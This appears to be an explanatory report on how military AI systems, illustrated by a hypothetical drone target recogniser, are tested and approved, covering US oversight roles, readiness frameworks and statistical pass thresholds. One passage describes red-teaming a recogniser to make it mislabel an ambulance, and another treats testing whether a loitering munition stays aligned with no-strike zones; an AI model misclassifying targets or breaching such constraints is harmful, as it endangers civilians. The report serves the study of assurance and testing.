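# Release criteria for military AI systems: numerical test thresholds and expert judgement

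## How a military AI system is approved for use

A release criterion is a condition that a system must meet before armed forces may use it in operations, or use it more widely. Some criteria are numerical, such as a limit on how often a sensor may miss its target. Others require a review board to be satisfied with the evidence. Most approvals use both. Approval decisions have become harder with machine learning, in which a program learns its rules from a large number of examples instead of having developers write them. Nobody can tell from inspecting such a program what it will do with a new input.

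Most public documents on the subject are American. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review published in October 2026 by Congress's audit office, the GAO, reports that the US Department of Defense (which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) counted 378 uses of AI across its organisations in February 2026. The uses range from automatic target recognition to AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps.

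The running example is a hypothetical small surveillance drone with a camera and an image recogniser, a model trained on labelled aerial photographs, mostly of dry, open country in summer. When the model finds something that resembles an armoured vehicle, it draws a box around it on the operator's screen. The operator looks at the picture and decides whether to report a sighting. The drone carries no weapon, and nothing happens to the vehicle unless a person acts on the report. The recogniser can miss a tank or mistake a tractor for an armoured vehicle.

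### Testing, evaluation and the decision to field

Testing produces data on how a system behaves, and evaluators judge that data against stated criteria. An official then decides separately whether to field the system, meaning to issue it to units for real use. For example, a test team might fly a drone over a range and record that its recogniser finds 180 of 200 vehicles. An evaluator then considers whether 90% is enough for a reconnaissance unit and whether the range resembled the places where the unit will fly. After reading the evaluation, the official may field the drone for daylight use only, or may field it despite a poor evaluation because the unit has nothing better.

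In the United States, different people hold these roles. The programme manager runs the development and, together with the contractor, most of the early testing. Each military service also has an operational test agency, which plans and runs the later, realistic tests. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a Pentagon official, oversees these agencies and is the defence secretary's main adviser on such testing. Under the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the director chooses which programmes go on an oversight list, monitors their tests and reports on them independently. Cuts in 2025 left the director with a much smaller staff. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees developmental testing, and that office approves the developmental test strategy for the largest programmes and advises on the rest.

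The decision belongs to the "milestone decision authority", a senior acquisition official whose rank depends on the size of the programme. Under the 2024 instruction, when the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment holds that role, he or she must consider the operational test reports but does not have to follow them. The statute behind the instruction, section 4171 of Title 10 of the US Code, bars a major weapon programme from going beyond low-rate production until initial operational testing is complete. It does not require a good result, so someone still has to judge what the test showed.

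The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) has a more limited role in testing. The office issues guidance on how to test AI and helps develop common tools. It also leads the department's adoption of AI. The CDAO reported to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when, according to GAO, the department moved the office to the under secretary for research and engineering, who also oversees developmental testing.

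### Developmental and operational testing

Engineers use developmental testing to find faults while there is still time to fix them. For the drone, they would run the recogniser on images they had kept out of training, then blur the images, darken them, change the camera angle and count the errors. They start this work early and have to repeat it for each new version of the model.

Operational testing measures whether typical users can do their job with the system. The Department of Defense requires trained operators to use a version that represents what units will receive. The test conditions must include relevant extremes of terrain and weather, the threats the system is likely to face during its life, and the other equipment it must work with. In the example, a reconnaissance platoon would fly the drone while another unit hid its vehicles under nets and jammed the radio link. The evaluators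 would assess "operational effectiveness", which here means whether the platoon found the armour in time. They would also assess "operational suitability", which includes reliability, upkeep, and the operator's workload and trust in the system. A recogniser with an excellent laboratory score can still do badly in these tests, for instance if it raises so many false alarms that the operator stops looking at the boxes.

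The department wants the two kinds of testing to overlap. Test agencies may reuse developmental data, or data from military exercises, if the data pass a formal scoring process. They must also re-examine data they have already accepted when later changes to hardware or software may have affected them. This second rule matters a good deal for machine learning, because retraining a recogniser on winter images can alter how it handles summer ones, whereas a repair to one part of an ordinary program usually leaves the rest unchanged.

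### The test master plan, thresholds and objectives

The test and evaluation master plan (TEMP) sets out in advance what the testers will do, how they will do it, and which criteria they will use to judge the results. The rules for writing one are in the Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024). The programme manager sets up a team of testers and other interested parties, which drafts the plan early enough to influence the request for bids and the contract. The finished plan counts as an agreement between the programme manager and the test organisations. They update it at later decision points or after a major change to the programme.

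Every plan must contain an "integrated decision support key". This is in effect a table that lists the coming decisions, the measures and criteria the system has to meet before the programme may continue past each one, and the live tests or simulations that will supply the data. The key matters for release criteria because a number set before the test is hard to adjust afterwards to fit a disappointing result. The manual lets each programme set its own numbers and calls for risks to be quantified only "where possible".

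American requirements traditionally give two values for a quantity. The threshold is the least acceptable value, and the objective is the value users would like, beyond which further improvement is not worth its cost. The drone's requirement might set a threshold of 90% of armoured vehicles found in daylight at two kilometres, with an objective of 97%. A recogniser that finds 93% meets the requirement even though it misses the objective, because only the threshold works as a release criterion. Developers can use the objective to see where more effort would still be welcome, and the buyer can give up some performance above the threshold for a lower price or weight.

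### Technology Readiness Levels

Programme documents often describe a system's progress by its Technology Readiness Level, a scale from 1 to 9 that NASA, the US space agency, devised in the 1970s and the Pentagon later adopted. In plain words the levels are these:

| Level | What exists at this level |
|---|---|
| 1 | Research on the basic principles |
| 2 | An idea for a practical use |
| 3 | Laboratory evidence that the critical function works |
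| 4 | Components working together in a laboratory |
| 5 | Components working together in a realistic, often simulated, environment |
| 6 | A prototype working in a realistic environment |
| 7 | A prototype working in an operational environment |
| 8 | The finished system, with its tests behind it |
| 9 | The finished system, with successful missions behind it |

Level 7 can be badly misleading for AI because it sounds close to an approval. Suppose the developers demonstrate the drone in August at a desert training area, with real soldiers and real tanks, and the recogniser finds nearly all the tanks. The drone has legitimately reached level 7. In February the same drone flies over a snow-covered forest and misses half the vehicles, because its model was trained on pictures of dark tanks against pale ground. The readiness scale measures how far a technology has progressed from idea to finished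 product, not the range of conditions covered by the demonstration.

If an engine runs well at minus 10 and at plus 40 degrees, engineers have good physical reasons to expect that it will run at 20. Testers have much weaker grounds for predicting how a learned model will behave in conditions they haven't tested. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists the reasons, including sensitivity to small changes in the input, the opacity of some models and a complicated dependence on the training data. It concludes that comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components, and that testers have trouble generalising from the tests they can run. Retraining adds to the problem because the project keeps the level it reached with the previous model.

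### Which documents bind

A criterion for an AI system can be written down in several places, and they differ a good deal in force.

| Kind of document | Example | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 4171 of Title 10 | The whole department, until Congress changes the law |
| Instruction or manual | The two December 2024 issuances on operational testing and master plans | The services and their programme managers, unless the department grants an exception |
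| Guidebook or framework | The 2025 guidebook on developmental testing of AI | Nobody; test teams may use it |
| Test master plan | The plan for the drone | The programme manager and the test organisations |
| Contract | The purchase of the recogniser | The supplier and the government as buyer |

Much of the detailed material on AI is in non-binding guidance. The main exception is a December 2024 manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The 2025 guidebook, by contrast, describes its guidance as consensus-based. It deals mainly with machine learning, because it treats older rule-based AI as "just software", and it leaves the testing of generative AI to a later edition.

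Advice of this kind carries more weight once someone writes it into a master plan or a contract, but that does not always happen. GAO asked ten defence organisations about one AI project each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four respondents said none of their project's requirements matched the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs. Ten selected projects cannot establish a rate for all 378, but the answers suggest that policy is not always put into practice.

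The requirements in the middle rows of the table have also become less firm. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth named test and evaluation among the "barriers" to AI that the department would treat as operational risks. A new team under Research and Engineering may waive requirements that do not come from statute, according to AI Spectrum India's *Pentagon Moves to Fast Track AI, Names New Chief Digital Officer*, and this covers requirements set by an instruction or a manual. Courtney, a US Navy officer, writes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper for programme managers, that Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January sets a 30-day "AI Model Parity requirement". This presses programmes to adopt new commercial models within about a month of their release, which leaves little time for an operational test. Congress has also loosened testing rules. The defence authorisation act for fiscal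 2026 includes an alternative test and evaluation pathway for new warfighting capabilities, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary*.

### Would the rules carry a programme office through?

Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined the written guidance for the Software Acquisition Pathway, the department's main route for buying software, which favours frequent small releases over one large delivery. They took two invented programmes through the planning phase. One is similar to the drone recogniser but more ambitious, combining camera, radar and signals intelligence to recommend targets to a human operator. The other is a conventional flight planner, which computes routes from known data by fixed rules. For each programme, they asked whether the guidance gave a programme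 office something it could act on in five areas. For the targeting system, they rated the answers "explicit", "partial" or "absent".

The flight planner raised few problems. The targeting system received a "partial" rating in four areas: data, cybersecurity and traceability, upkeep after fielding, and human oversight. Only testing received an "explicit" rating, and that depended on supplementary CDAO guidance. The core instructions require a test strategy, but Lugo and Davis found that they contain little on how to accept a system whose output varies, such as how to state a performance criterion in terms of probability or how to map the conditions under which the system works. The supplement covers these topics. A programme office that does not know of it may well test the targeting system like the flight planner, with a fixed input and one expected answer.

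A single analyst assigned all the ratings, for a hypothetical programme, so they are informed judgements rather than measurements. The list of documents dates from November 2025 and includes the general testing instruction of 2020, but it omits the December 2024 issuances that replaced the instruction's operational part. The finding on testing is therefore probably too harsh on operational testing. An "explicit" rating means only that guidance calls for an office to define acceptable performance, and the office still has to choose the number.

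Lugo and Davis's finding on upkeep looks stronger. They found no clear trigger in the core guidance for sending a retrained model back for approval, and they warn that offices may treat a substantial change to a model as an ordinary software update. This could happen with the drone without anyone meaning to skip approval. If the developers add winter images, retrain the recogniser and send the new version to the units, the units will be flying drones with a model that nobody has approved.

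### The framework that Congress ordered

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act, directs the defence secretary to set up a cross-department team under the CDAO to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. The act became law on 18 December 2025, and the framework was not yet due at the start of December 2026. It must include performance standards, testing procedures, documentation requirements and time periods for validating models, and must match the level of assessment to the risk of the use. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) notes that another section of the act orders a security policy for the department's AI, covering threats such as poisoned training data.

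The team was due by 1 June 2026, but public sources do not make clear whether the department met that date. The framework is due by 1 June 2027, and the department then has until 1 January 2028 to assess all its "major" AI systems against it.

That assessment will mostly apply after release, because the definition of a major system excludes anything still in development or testing that the department has not deployed. A major system must also have at least 500 users a year and a link to an important information system, so a drone recogniser used by a few platoons could easily fall outside the definition. For models the department is still considering, the U.S. Congress asked the team to write department-wide guidelines, and how binding they are will depend on what the team writes.

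The next year's bill may affect the drone more directly. In May 2026 a House subcommittee put forward its part of that bill, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. The draft would make the department revise Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, and set requirements for approval, testing and "rapid revalidation". The requirements would also apply to AI that supports or materially influences decisions about the use of force, even where a human makes the decision. Congress was still working on the bill in early December.

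## What makes a criterion quantitative or qualitative

Laws and manuals can oblige a programme office to set release criteria, but the office still has to write them. People tend to call a criterion quantitative if it contains a number and qualitative if it doesn't. This is too crude, because a number can stand for somebody's opinion, and a criterion without one can rest on careful measurement. It is more useful to split each criterion into three parts:

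- The observation is what evaluators look at, such as the share of vehicles found in a set of photographs, or an operator's answers in an interview.
- The cut-off is the point at which the result becomes acceptable. A threshold is a cut-off in the form of a number.
- The authority is whoever may declare the criterion met, or waive it.

Each part can be numerical or judged. An observation is numerical if evaluators count or measure something by a fixed procedure, so that a second team would get about the same result. A cut-off is numerical if a value in the plan separates a pass from a fail, and judged if someone decides whether the results are good enough after seeing them. The authority is rarely numerical, because normally a person signs off. It would be numerical if a program blocked every version of the drone's recogniser that found fewer than 90% of vehicles, and nobody could overrule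 it. A board's vote is still a judgement, even though it produces a number, because the votes are opinions.

Tate, an analyst at the nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses, uses a similar division in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (2021). The paper calls a system "assured" when the relevant authorities have enough confidence in it to authorise its use in a specified context. Whether a system is assured depends on whose trust matters, how much confidence that authority requires given the risks and benefits, and how much confidence the evidence justifies. The same test report can therefore be enough for one decision but not another. An official who allows the drone to fly over an empty test range needs much less evidence about its recogniser than one who issues it to a reconnaissance unit.

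### Four criteria taken apart

In a requirement of 95% recall on an independent test set, the observation and the cut-off are both numerical. Recall is the share of the real armoured vehicles in the test pictures that the recogniser finds, so with 400 vehicles in the set, it must find at least 380. The test set is independent if the developers have never seen it and it shares no item with the training data. People still used judgement to choose the photographs, to decide whether a turret showing under a net counts as a vehicle, and to prefer 95% to 90%. But they made these choices before anyone knew the result, and other people can inspect them. The authority is usually still a person, who may accept 93% if a unit badly needs the drone.

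Suppose a panel has to score the drone's explainability (how well people can understand why it produced a given output), and the plan requires at least 4 out of 5. The cut-off is a number, but each panel member has only looked at the system and expressed an opinion as a number, without measuring anything. There is no reason to think the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 4 to 5, and a different panel might well give a 3. The score would be closer to a measurement if the plan described each grade in writing and if panels working separately usually agreed.

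*Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025) proposes a "trustworthiness metric" for the Pentagon's developmental testers. The paper describes the metric as quantitative, but the test lead, the programme's management and other experts fill in its checklists. One entry concerns whether the requirements give priority to "interpretable and explainable AI models", and two careful people could easily answer it differently. Other entries are closer to plain fact, such as whether the requirements define the limits of the hardware. If they do, the paper advises testing up to those limits, and if they don't, testing until the hardware fails. This is a sensible way to plan tests, which is all the paper proposes, but a programme office that used the results as a release criterion would be treating opinions as measurements.

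In red-teaming, people deliberately try to make a system fail. The criterion "no violation found in red-teaming" sets a numerical cut-off of zero failures of a forbidden kind, but the count depends on how hard the team tries. A team with one afternoon will probably find fewer violations than a team with two months and full access to the model, so a weaker effort gives a better result. To make the count meaningful, the plan has to fix the effort as well. It might require two outside teams, each with 200 hours and a copy of the recogniser, to try to make it mark an ambulance as an armoured vehicle. Someone still has to judge whether the teams are any good. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that revised definitions of "red-teaming" and "safety case" have undermined established methods of assurance. If that is right, an office that asks for red-teaming without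 specifying what it must involve may get much less than it expected.

"Operators understand the system's limits" contains no number, and as it stands all three parts are judged. An office could make the observation more numerical by giving operators a written test on the conditions in which the recogniser fails, or by running an exercise in which some of the boxes on the screen are wrong and counting how many the operators reject. Both measure something narrower than understanding. Exercises may also overstate how well operators will perform in deployment. Tate describes AI systems for reading medical images that helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments, but led to higher costs and no better detection in ordinary clinical practice. One explanation is that people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. A drone operator who checks every box during an evaluation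 may stop doing so by the third week of a deployment.

This criterion should not carry less weight just because it is hard to quantify. Pfaff (2026) argues in *From Reliability to Fit* that armed forces should shift their attention from the model's reliability to how well it fits into a team of people and machines. On that view, what the operators understand could matter more than whether recall is 93% or 95%.

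### Where "justified confidence" comes from

American defence documents often describe the aim of this testing as "justified confidence", meaning confidence that rests on evidence. The term became common after the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up, used it in its 2021 final report. The report's chapter *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* warns that leaders will not adopt AI systems, and operators will not use them, if the systems routinely fail or behave unpredictably.

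In a footnote, the commission credits the term to ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1, a 2019 international standard on systems and software assurance, which defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence". The standard calls for stronger grounds where people depend more heavily on a system. By that reasoning, a drone whose sightings an operator checks needs less supporting evidence than a drone that attacks what it finds.

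NSCAI considered traditional testing "not sufficient" for AI and found that agencies lacked common metrics for trustworthiness. It did not set a cut-off, so agencies would have to decide how much confidence is enough in the circumstances and how well a machine should perform compared with people. For the drone, the comparison with people could mean requiring the recogniser to find at least as many vehicles as a trained analyst looking at the same pictures.

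The term has since spread. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, held an Army workshop on it in September 2022, recorded in *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023). In Britain, the University of York uses the term on its *Assurance* page to describe what a safety case (a structured argument from evidence) should create.

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, points out that "confidence" means different things to different people. Testers set conditions for releasing a system to the field. Users care less about tests in controlled settings than about how the system behaves in operations and what happens when it fails. Policymakers who must approve an AI-enabled weapon want to know its boundary conditions and the possible consequences of a failure. These groups could reasonably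 reach different decisions from the same recall figure. The study recommends that the Air Force adopt Tate's framework, which at least requires people to state whose confidence they mean.

### The AI Readiness Framework

*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) proposes an "AI Readiness Framework" with five criteria, one of which is justified confidence. Browne is a US Air Force test pilot and programme manager, and Bailey heads a department at the National Intelligence University. The framework is meant as a counterpart to the Technology Readiness Levels that also covers data, oversight and the people who will use a system. It is restricted to AI that does a specific task under human supervision, which would include the drone's recogniser. Each criterion has a minimum standard that a system must meet to pass.

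Alignment is the degree to which a system's objectives, behaviour and outputs agree with the goals, ethical constraints and rules of engagement that commanders have set. For example, a loitering munition, which circles an area while it looks for a target, must respect no-strike zones. Browne and Bailey think that testers can partly assess alignment with scenario tests and checklists. They suggest that a system might pass if "extensive testing" reveals no violation of certain constraints but, like the red-teaming criterion above, this doesn't specify how much testing is required. Until standard tests exist, panels of experts could look for signs of misalignment in the system's design and logs. Browne and Bailey admit that how much alignment is enough is partly a normative question, that complete assurance is arguably impossible, and that heavy constraints may make a system less effective.

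Browne and Bailey define justified confidence as evidence-based assurance that the system will do its job reliably and within acceptable margins of risk. It is the most measurable of the five. Evaluators can record false alarms, misses and failures across many scenarios, and can measure how well the operator and the system perform together. The cut-off depends on the mission. A 5% error rate might be tolerable in a system that only makes recommendations, but not in one that controls a lethal weapon. Browne and Bailey concede that no amount of testing gives complete confidence. Testers may need thousands of simulated sorties, which takes time and money.

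Governance covers the organisation's control over the system throughout its life. Browne and Bailey would look for accountable people, records of each model version, monitoring in the field and a way to shut the system off. They acknowledge that the quality of governance is hard to quantify and that formal processes can turn into box-checking. They propose concrete indicators instead, such as whether an independent organisation has certified the system or whether the programme has carried out a safety board's recommendations. An evaluator can answer these questions with yes or no, but the value of the answer depends on the quality of the certifying organisation or safety board.

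Data readiness concerns whether the training and test data suit the task, and whether the programme can obtain new data as conditions change. Browne and Bailey believe that programmes can measure this today, using statistics on the dataset and how well it covers the expected inputs. In one of their examples, which is close to this report's drone example, a vision model trained only on summer images would have low data readiness for winter. They recognise that nobody can collect representative data for every future battlefield and that simulated data may differ from reality. Programmes would therefore have to state the gaps and plan mitigations, but would not have to fill them all.

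Human readiness is how prepared operators, commanders and support staff are. It includes their training, the tactics for using the system, the interface design and whether people trust the outputs to the right degree. Browne and Bailey accept that the assessment can be subjective, and suggest supporting it with training completion rates, exercise results and simulator certification. People can train fully only when the system or a good simulator exists. Before first deployment, Browne and Bailey would accept a minimum, such as trained key personnel and a first set of procedures.

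The table sorts the five criteria by observation, cut-off and authority, as far as Browne and Bailey's suggestions allow.

| Criterion | Observation | Cut-off | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Mixed: counts of violations, and experts' reading of designs and logs | Numerical in form (no violations), but someone judges how much testing is enough | Judged: commanders must be satisfied |
| Justified confidence | Mostly numerical: error and failure rates | Numerical once someone has chosen a value for the mission | Judged: decision-makers weigh the remaining risk |
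| Governance | Mostly judged, with some yes-or-no indicators | Judged | Judged: a review board |
| Data readiness | Mostly numerical: statistics on the dataset | Judged: someone decides what is sufficient | Not specified |
| Human readiness | Mixed: training records, exercise results and interviews | Numerical if the plan sets a share of qualified operators, otherwise judged | Not specified |

### Thresholds without values

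Browne and Bailey call their criteria qualitative, yet they write about thresholds and propose a dashboard for each system. These ideas are compatible because evaluators would count many things and people would then decide whether the counts were good enough. The choice of what to count is more questionable. The dashboard would display the number of test cases passed, the percentage of required data collected and the hours of training completed. The last two figures measure how much work was done. The drone's operators could complete every planned hour of training and still trust a wrong box over a snowy field, and the percentage of required data depends on who decided what was required.

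They also give few numerical values. They treat a 10% rate of hallucination, meaning plausible but false output, as too high and mention a technique that reduced the rate to 0.1% in tests, but they don't specify a passing threshold between these figures. There is a good reason for this, since a logistics tool and a weapon should not have the same limit. However, two programme offices could apply the framework in good faith and release systems of very different quality.

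Browne and Bailey give one of the few precise numbers. They suggest that formal verification, a mathematical proof about how a program behaves, could establish that a weapon will not fire unless it classifies the target as hostile with more than 99% confidence. Such a proof would show that the weapon obeys this rule, but not that the model is right 99 times out of 100, because the 99% is the model's own score. Testers would have to measure the model's accuracy separately.

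The criteria also overlap. A recogniser that fails at dusk would do badly on both data readiness and justified confidence, and how well the operator and system perform together falls under both justified confidence and human readiness. This does little harm if a system must pass each criterion separately, but an office that added the results into an overall score would count the same fault twice.

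### Urgent need and show-stoppers

Browne and Bailey would allow a system to be deployed with one criterion only partly met if the need were urgent, provided that people knew about the shortfall and adopted mitigations. They also say that a low score on some criteria, such as alignment and confidence, should block deployment until developers correct the problem. They give no rule for telling these situations apart.

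It is also unclear who would decide whether to accept a shortfall. They recommend that an independent team do the assessment, to offset the developers' optimism, but the team that reports a shortfall may not have the authority to accept it. They come closest to an answer on explainability, where they say that "leadership" would have to waive the requirement knowingly.

Some power to override is probably unavoidable. The National Academies cite a speaker who expected some AI capabilities to perform so well that leaders would have to consider fielding them without full trust. But once a system is late and a unit is waiting for it, every need may start to look urgent. If the department adopted a framework like this one by instruction, the Pentagon's new waiver team could also set it aside.

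A programme office could reduce the problem by stating in the test master plan, before anyone has seen the results, which criteria nobody may waive for a given use and which official may waive the others. For the drone, the plan might allow a waiver for missing winter images if units fly it only in summer, but no waiver for the operator's check before a sighting goes into a report.

### Has anyone tried the framework?

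Browne and Bailey write that they "demonstrate the framework's feasibility" with current tools and practices. They support this by surveying resources that exist or are under development, including simulators, test infrastructure and training courses. They make a reasonable case that evaluators could collect most of the evidence. However, they did not apply the framework to a real system, so it is still unknown whether evaluators could use that evidence to make consistent decisions. A convincing trial would have two teams assess the same systems separately and compare their verdicts, then follow the systems into service to see whether those that passed had fewer serious failures. Browne and Bailey themselves recommend starting with pilot programmes.

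An earlier version, *A Proposed Framework for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Technology Readiness Assessments* (Browne, Pike and Bailey, 2024), set out an "AI Readiness Level" (AIRL) with the same five criteria and applied it to hypothetical systems. Many of these had high Technology Readiness Levels but fell short on the new criteria. *RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026) reports that the earlier work also drew on interviews with defence experts, who considered Technology Readiness Levels ineffective for AI, and that systems at level 9 on that scale could score as low as AIRL 1. Because the systems were hypothetical, this gap is not evidence that a low AIRL predicts problems in the field. The 2025 paper mentions high and moderate "Data Readiness Levels" but defines no numbered steps.

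Vasquez and colleagues then built a nine-level scale from three other frameworks and also called it AIRL. Their classifier uses a language model to read a description of a project and propose a level based on the most realistic setting in which the project has worked. The model also makes six separate checks, each for an admitted weakness in a single area, such as data quality or the legality of using the data. Each weakness caps the level at 6 or 4, and an ordinary program takes the lowest figure. In a final review, the model may lower the result but never raise it. Strong test results therefore cannot make up for a known data problem, whereas Browne and Bailey would sometimes let urgent need outweigh one. The classifier applies no penalty when a description leaves out an area entirely. A military approver should be wary of copying that rule, because missing evidence should normally count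 as a gap in a release decision.

A readiness score such as "level 6" means little unless the programme also states which scale it used and who applied it. Vasquez and colleagues used the same language model to rate ten graduate theses with four combinations of scale and method, and the average level ranged from 4.5 to 6.2. A thesis on detecting tomatoes received a 7 on a version of the Technology Readiness Levels adapted for AI, and a 4 or a 5 from the other combinations. No expert had rated the theses, so it is impossible to tell which score was most accurate, and ten theses from one institution are a small sample.

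Published criticism directly addressing Browne and Bailey is hard to find. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, has criticised the broader practice of replacing established military safety standards with ill-defined tests of "alignment" or "capabilities". Browne and Bailey's alignment criterion is ill-defined in this sense, since they cannot say how much alignment is enough. The objection to replacing established standards applies less well to them, because they want to add their criteria to the existing assessment and keep most of it, including the demonstration in operational conditions.

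## What a numerical test threshold proves

A report that the drone's recogniser found 180 of 200 vehicles describes a past test, but the programme office needs to know how often the recogniser will miss vehicles once a unit starts flying the drone. Statistical methods can estimate that rate from the test result, though the estimate depends on how the team collected the test images and on choices that someone has to make beforehand.

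### Observed rates and true rates

The recogniser missed 20 of the 200 vehicles in that test, an observed miss rate of 10%. The true miss rate is the share of vehicles it would miss over an endless series of encounters in the same conditions, and nobody can observe it directly. If the team repeated the test with another 200 vehicles, it might count 15 or 26 misses even if the recogniser hadn't changed.

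The team can, however, calculate an upper bound on the true miss rate by finding how high it could be before a result this good became unlikely. If the true miss rate were about 14%, only one test in twenty would end with 20 misses or fewer. The upper bound is therefore about 14% at a confidence level of 95%, so the result is still consistent with a recogniser that finds only 86% of vehicles.

The distinction affects how an office should word its threshold. If the master plan requires the recogniser to find 90% of the vehicles in the test, 180 out of 200 is a pass. If the plan requires 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 90%, the recogniser has to find 188. A plan that requires only "90% of vehicles found" could mean either, and the supplier and the test team will probably argue about it after the test.

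The confidence level is how often the procedure would give a correct bound if the team repeated the test many times. Readers can easily misread it as the probability that this particular recogniser is good enough. Kalra and Paddock point out in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND study of self-driving cars, that once the data are in, the true rate either lies within the bound or doesn't. To calculate a probability that it does, evaluators would have to start with some view, formed before the test, of how good the recogniser was likely to be.

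The choice of 95% is a convention. Kalra and Paddock note that 95% and 99% are both common, and that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% for vehicle components.

### Tests that allow no failures

Suppose the office wants 95% confidence that the true miss rate is below 1%, and the test team allows no misses. The team then has to work out how many vehicles the recogniser must find in a row.

If the true miss rate is *p*, the recogniser finds any one vehicle with probability 1 − *p*. It finds *n* vehicles in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, provided that the trials are independent. The team wants a recogniser that is exactly at the limit to have no more than a 5% chance of a clean run:

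(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides, and reversing the inequality because ln(1 − *p*) is negative, gives:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For a limit of 1%, this is −2.9957 divided by −0.01005, or 298.1, so the team needs 299 trials. The same calculation for stricter limits gives:

| Limit on the true miss rate | Trials needed without a miss (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
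| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

At 95% confidence, the number of trials needed is about 3 divided by the limit, so a limit ten times stricter takes about ten times as many trials. Higher confidence also takes more trials. For a limit of 1%, the recogniser would need 69 error-free trials at 50% confidence and 459 at 99%.

How practical these numbers are depends on what counts as a trial. A computer can process 2,995 labelled photographs in minutes. It would be much harder to arrange 2,995 encounters with real vehicles that an opposing unit is trying to hide, but such encounters are closer to what the drone will face in use.

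### Good systems that fail and bad systems that pass

A failure-free test gives good protection against bad systems, but it also often rejects good ones. A recogniser with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, has a 0.995²⁹⁹, or about 22%, chance of finding 299 vehicles in a row, so the test would reject it nearly four times out of five. To pass nine times out of ten, a recogniser would need a miss rate of about 0.035%, almost thirty times better than the requirement.

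Statisticians treat rejecting a good system and accepting a bad one as separate errors. The 299-trial test gives a recogniser at or above the limit at most a 5% chance of being accepted, but it puts no cap on the chance of rejecting a good one. If the army rejects a recogniser that would have worked, its reconnaissance platoons will keep searching the video by eye, and they may miss more vehicles than the recogniser would have.

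The remedy is a longer test that permits some misses. Kalra and Paddock give the general formula, which adds up the probabilities of zero misses, one miss and so on up to the number allowed. The team then chooses enough trials for that total to be no more than 5% at the limit. The tests in this table all give 95% confidence that the true miss rate is below 1%:

| Misses allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.5% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.1% |
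|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57% | Over 99% |
| 10 | 1,693 | 77% | Over 99% |

A recogniser at the 1% limit has about a 5% chance of passing any of these tests, so the extra trials only help good recognisers. An office should therefore decide how good a recogniser must be to deserve a pass, as well as how bad it must be to deserve rejection. With a threshold of 1% and an objective of 0.5%, for example, it could ask for a test that a recogniser at the objective would pass at least three times out of four. The test in the bottom row meets that condition, but it needs nearly six times as many trials as the failure-free test.

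### Repeated attempts

Allowing retests makes a pass weaker evidence. A supplier whose recogniser fails will often ask for another try, which may sound fair because good systems often fail too. A recogniser with a true miss rate of exactly 1% has about a 4.95% chance of passing the 299-trial test on each attempt. If it gets five attempts, each with new images, its chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.9505⁵, or about 22%, even if nobody cheats. If the office then files only the successful run, it will claim 95% confidence from a procedure that provides about 78%.

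If the recogniser has not changed between attempts, the simplest solution is to pool all the trials and count every miss. The office can also fix the number of attempts in advance and require more clean trials in each. To keep the overall risk at 5% over five attempts, it would need 457 clean trials per attempt instead of 299.

The right policy is less clear when the developers have changed the model after a failure. If they have corrected a real fault, a new test is justified. If the change was trivial, a new test only gives essentially the same model another chance to pass by luck. A pass alone won't show which kind of change they made. The office can at least require the supplier to explain the cause of each failure before granting a retest, and it should keep the failed runs in the record that goes to the approving official.

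### Averages and weak conditions

The calculations so far assume that the recogniser has a single true miss rate. In practice the rate will vary with the light, weather and ground, and a low average can hide a dangerously high rate in some conditions.

Suppose the recogniser finds 881 of 900 vehicles by day (98%) and 79 of 100 at dusk (79%). Overall it has found 960 of 1,000, or 96%, which passes a 90% threshold. But with only 100 dusk trials, the true dusk figure could be as low as 71% at 95% confidence. The 96% also depends on the test team's decision to run nine tenths of the trials in daylight. If a platoon meets half its vehicles at dusk, the same recogniser will find about 88% of them, which is below the threshold.

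*CUBICS* (2026), a method for estimating the performance of safety-relevant machine learning, uses a separate failure probability for each situation. Evaluators can then weight the situations by how often the system will meet them. Driverless taxis may be a real example of failure rates that vary by situation. An independent study found that Waymo's driverless taxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as the exception to that average.

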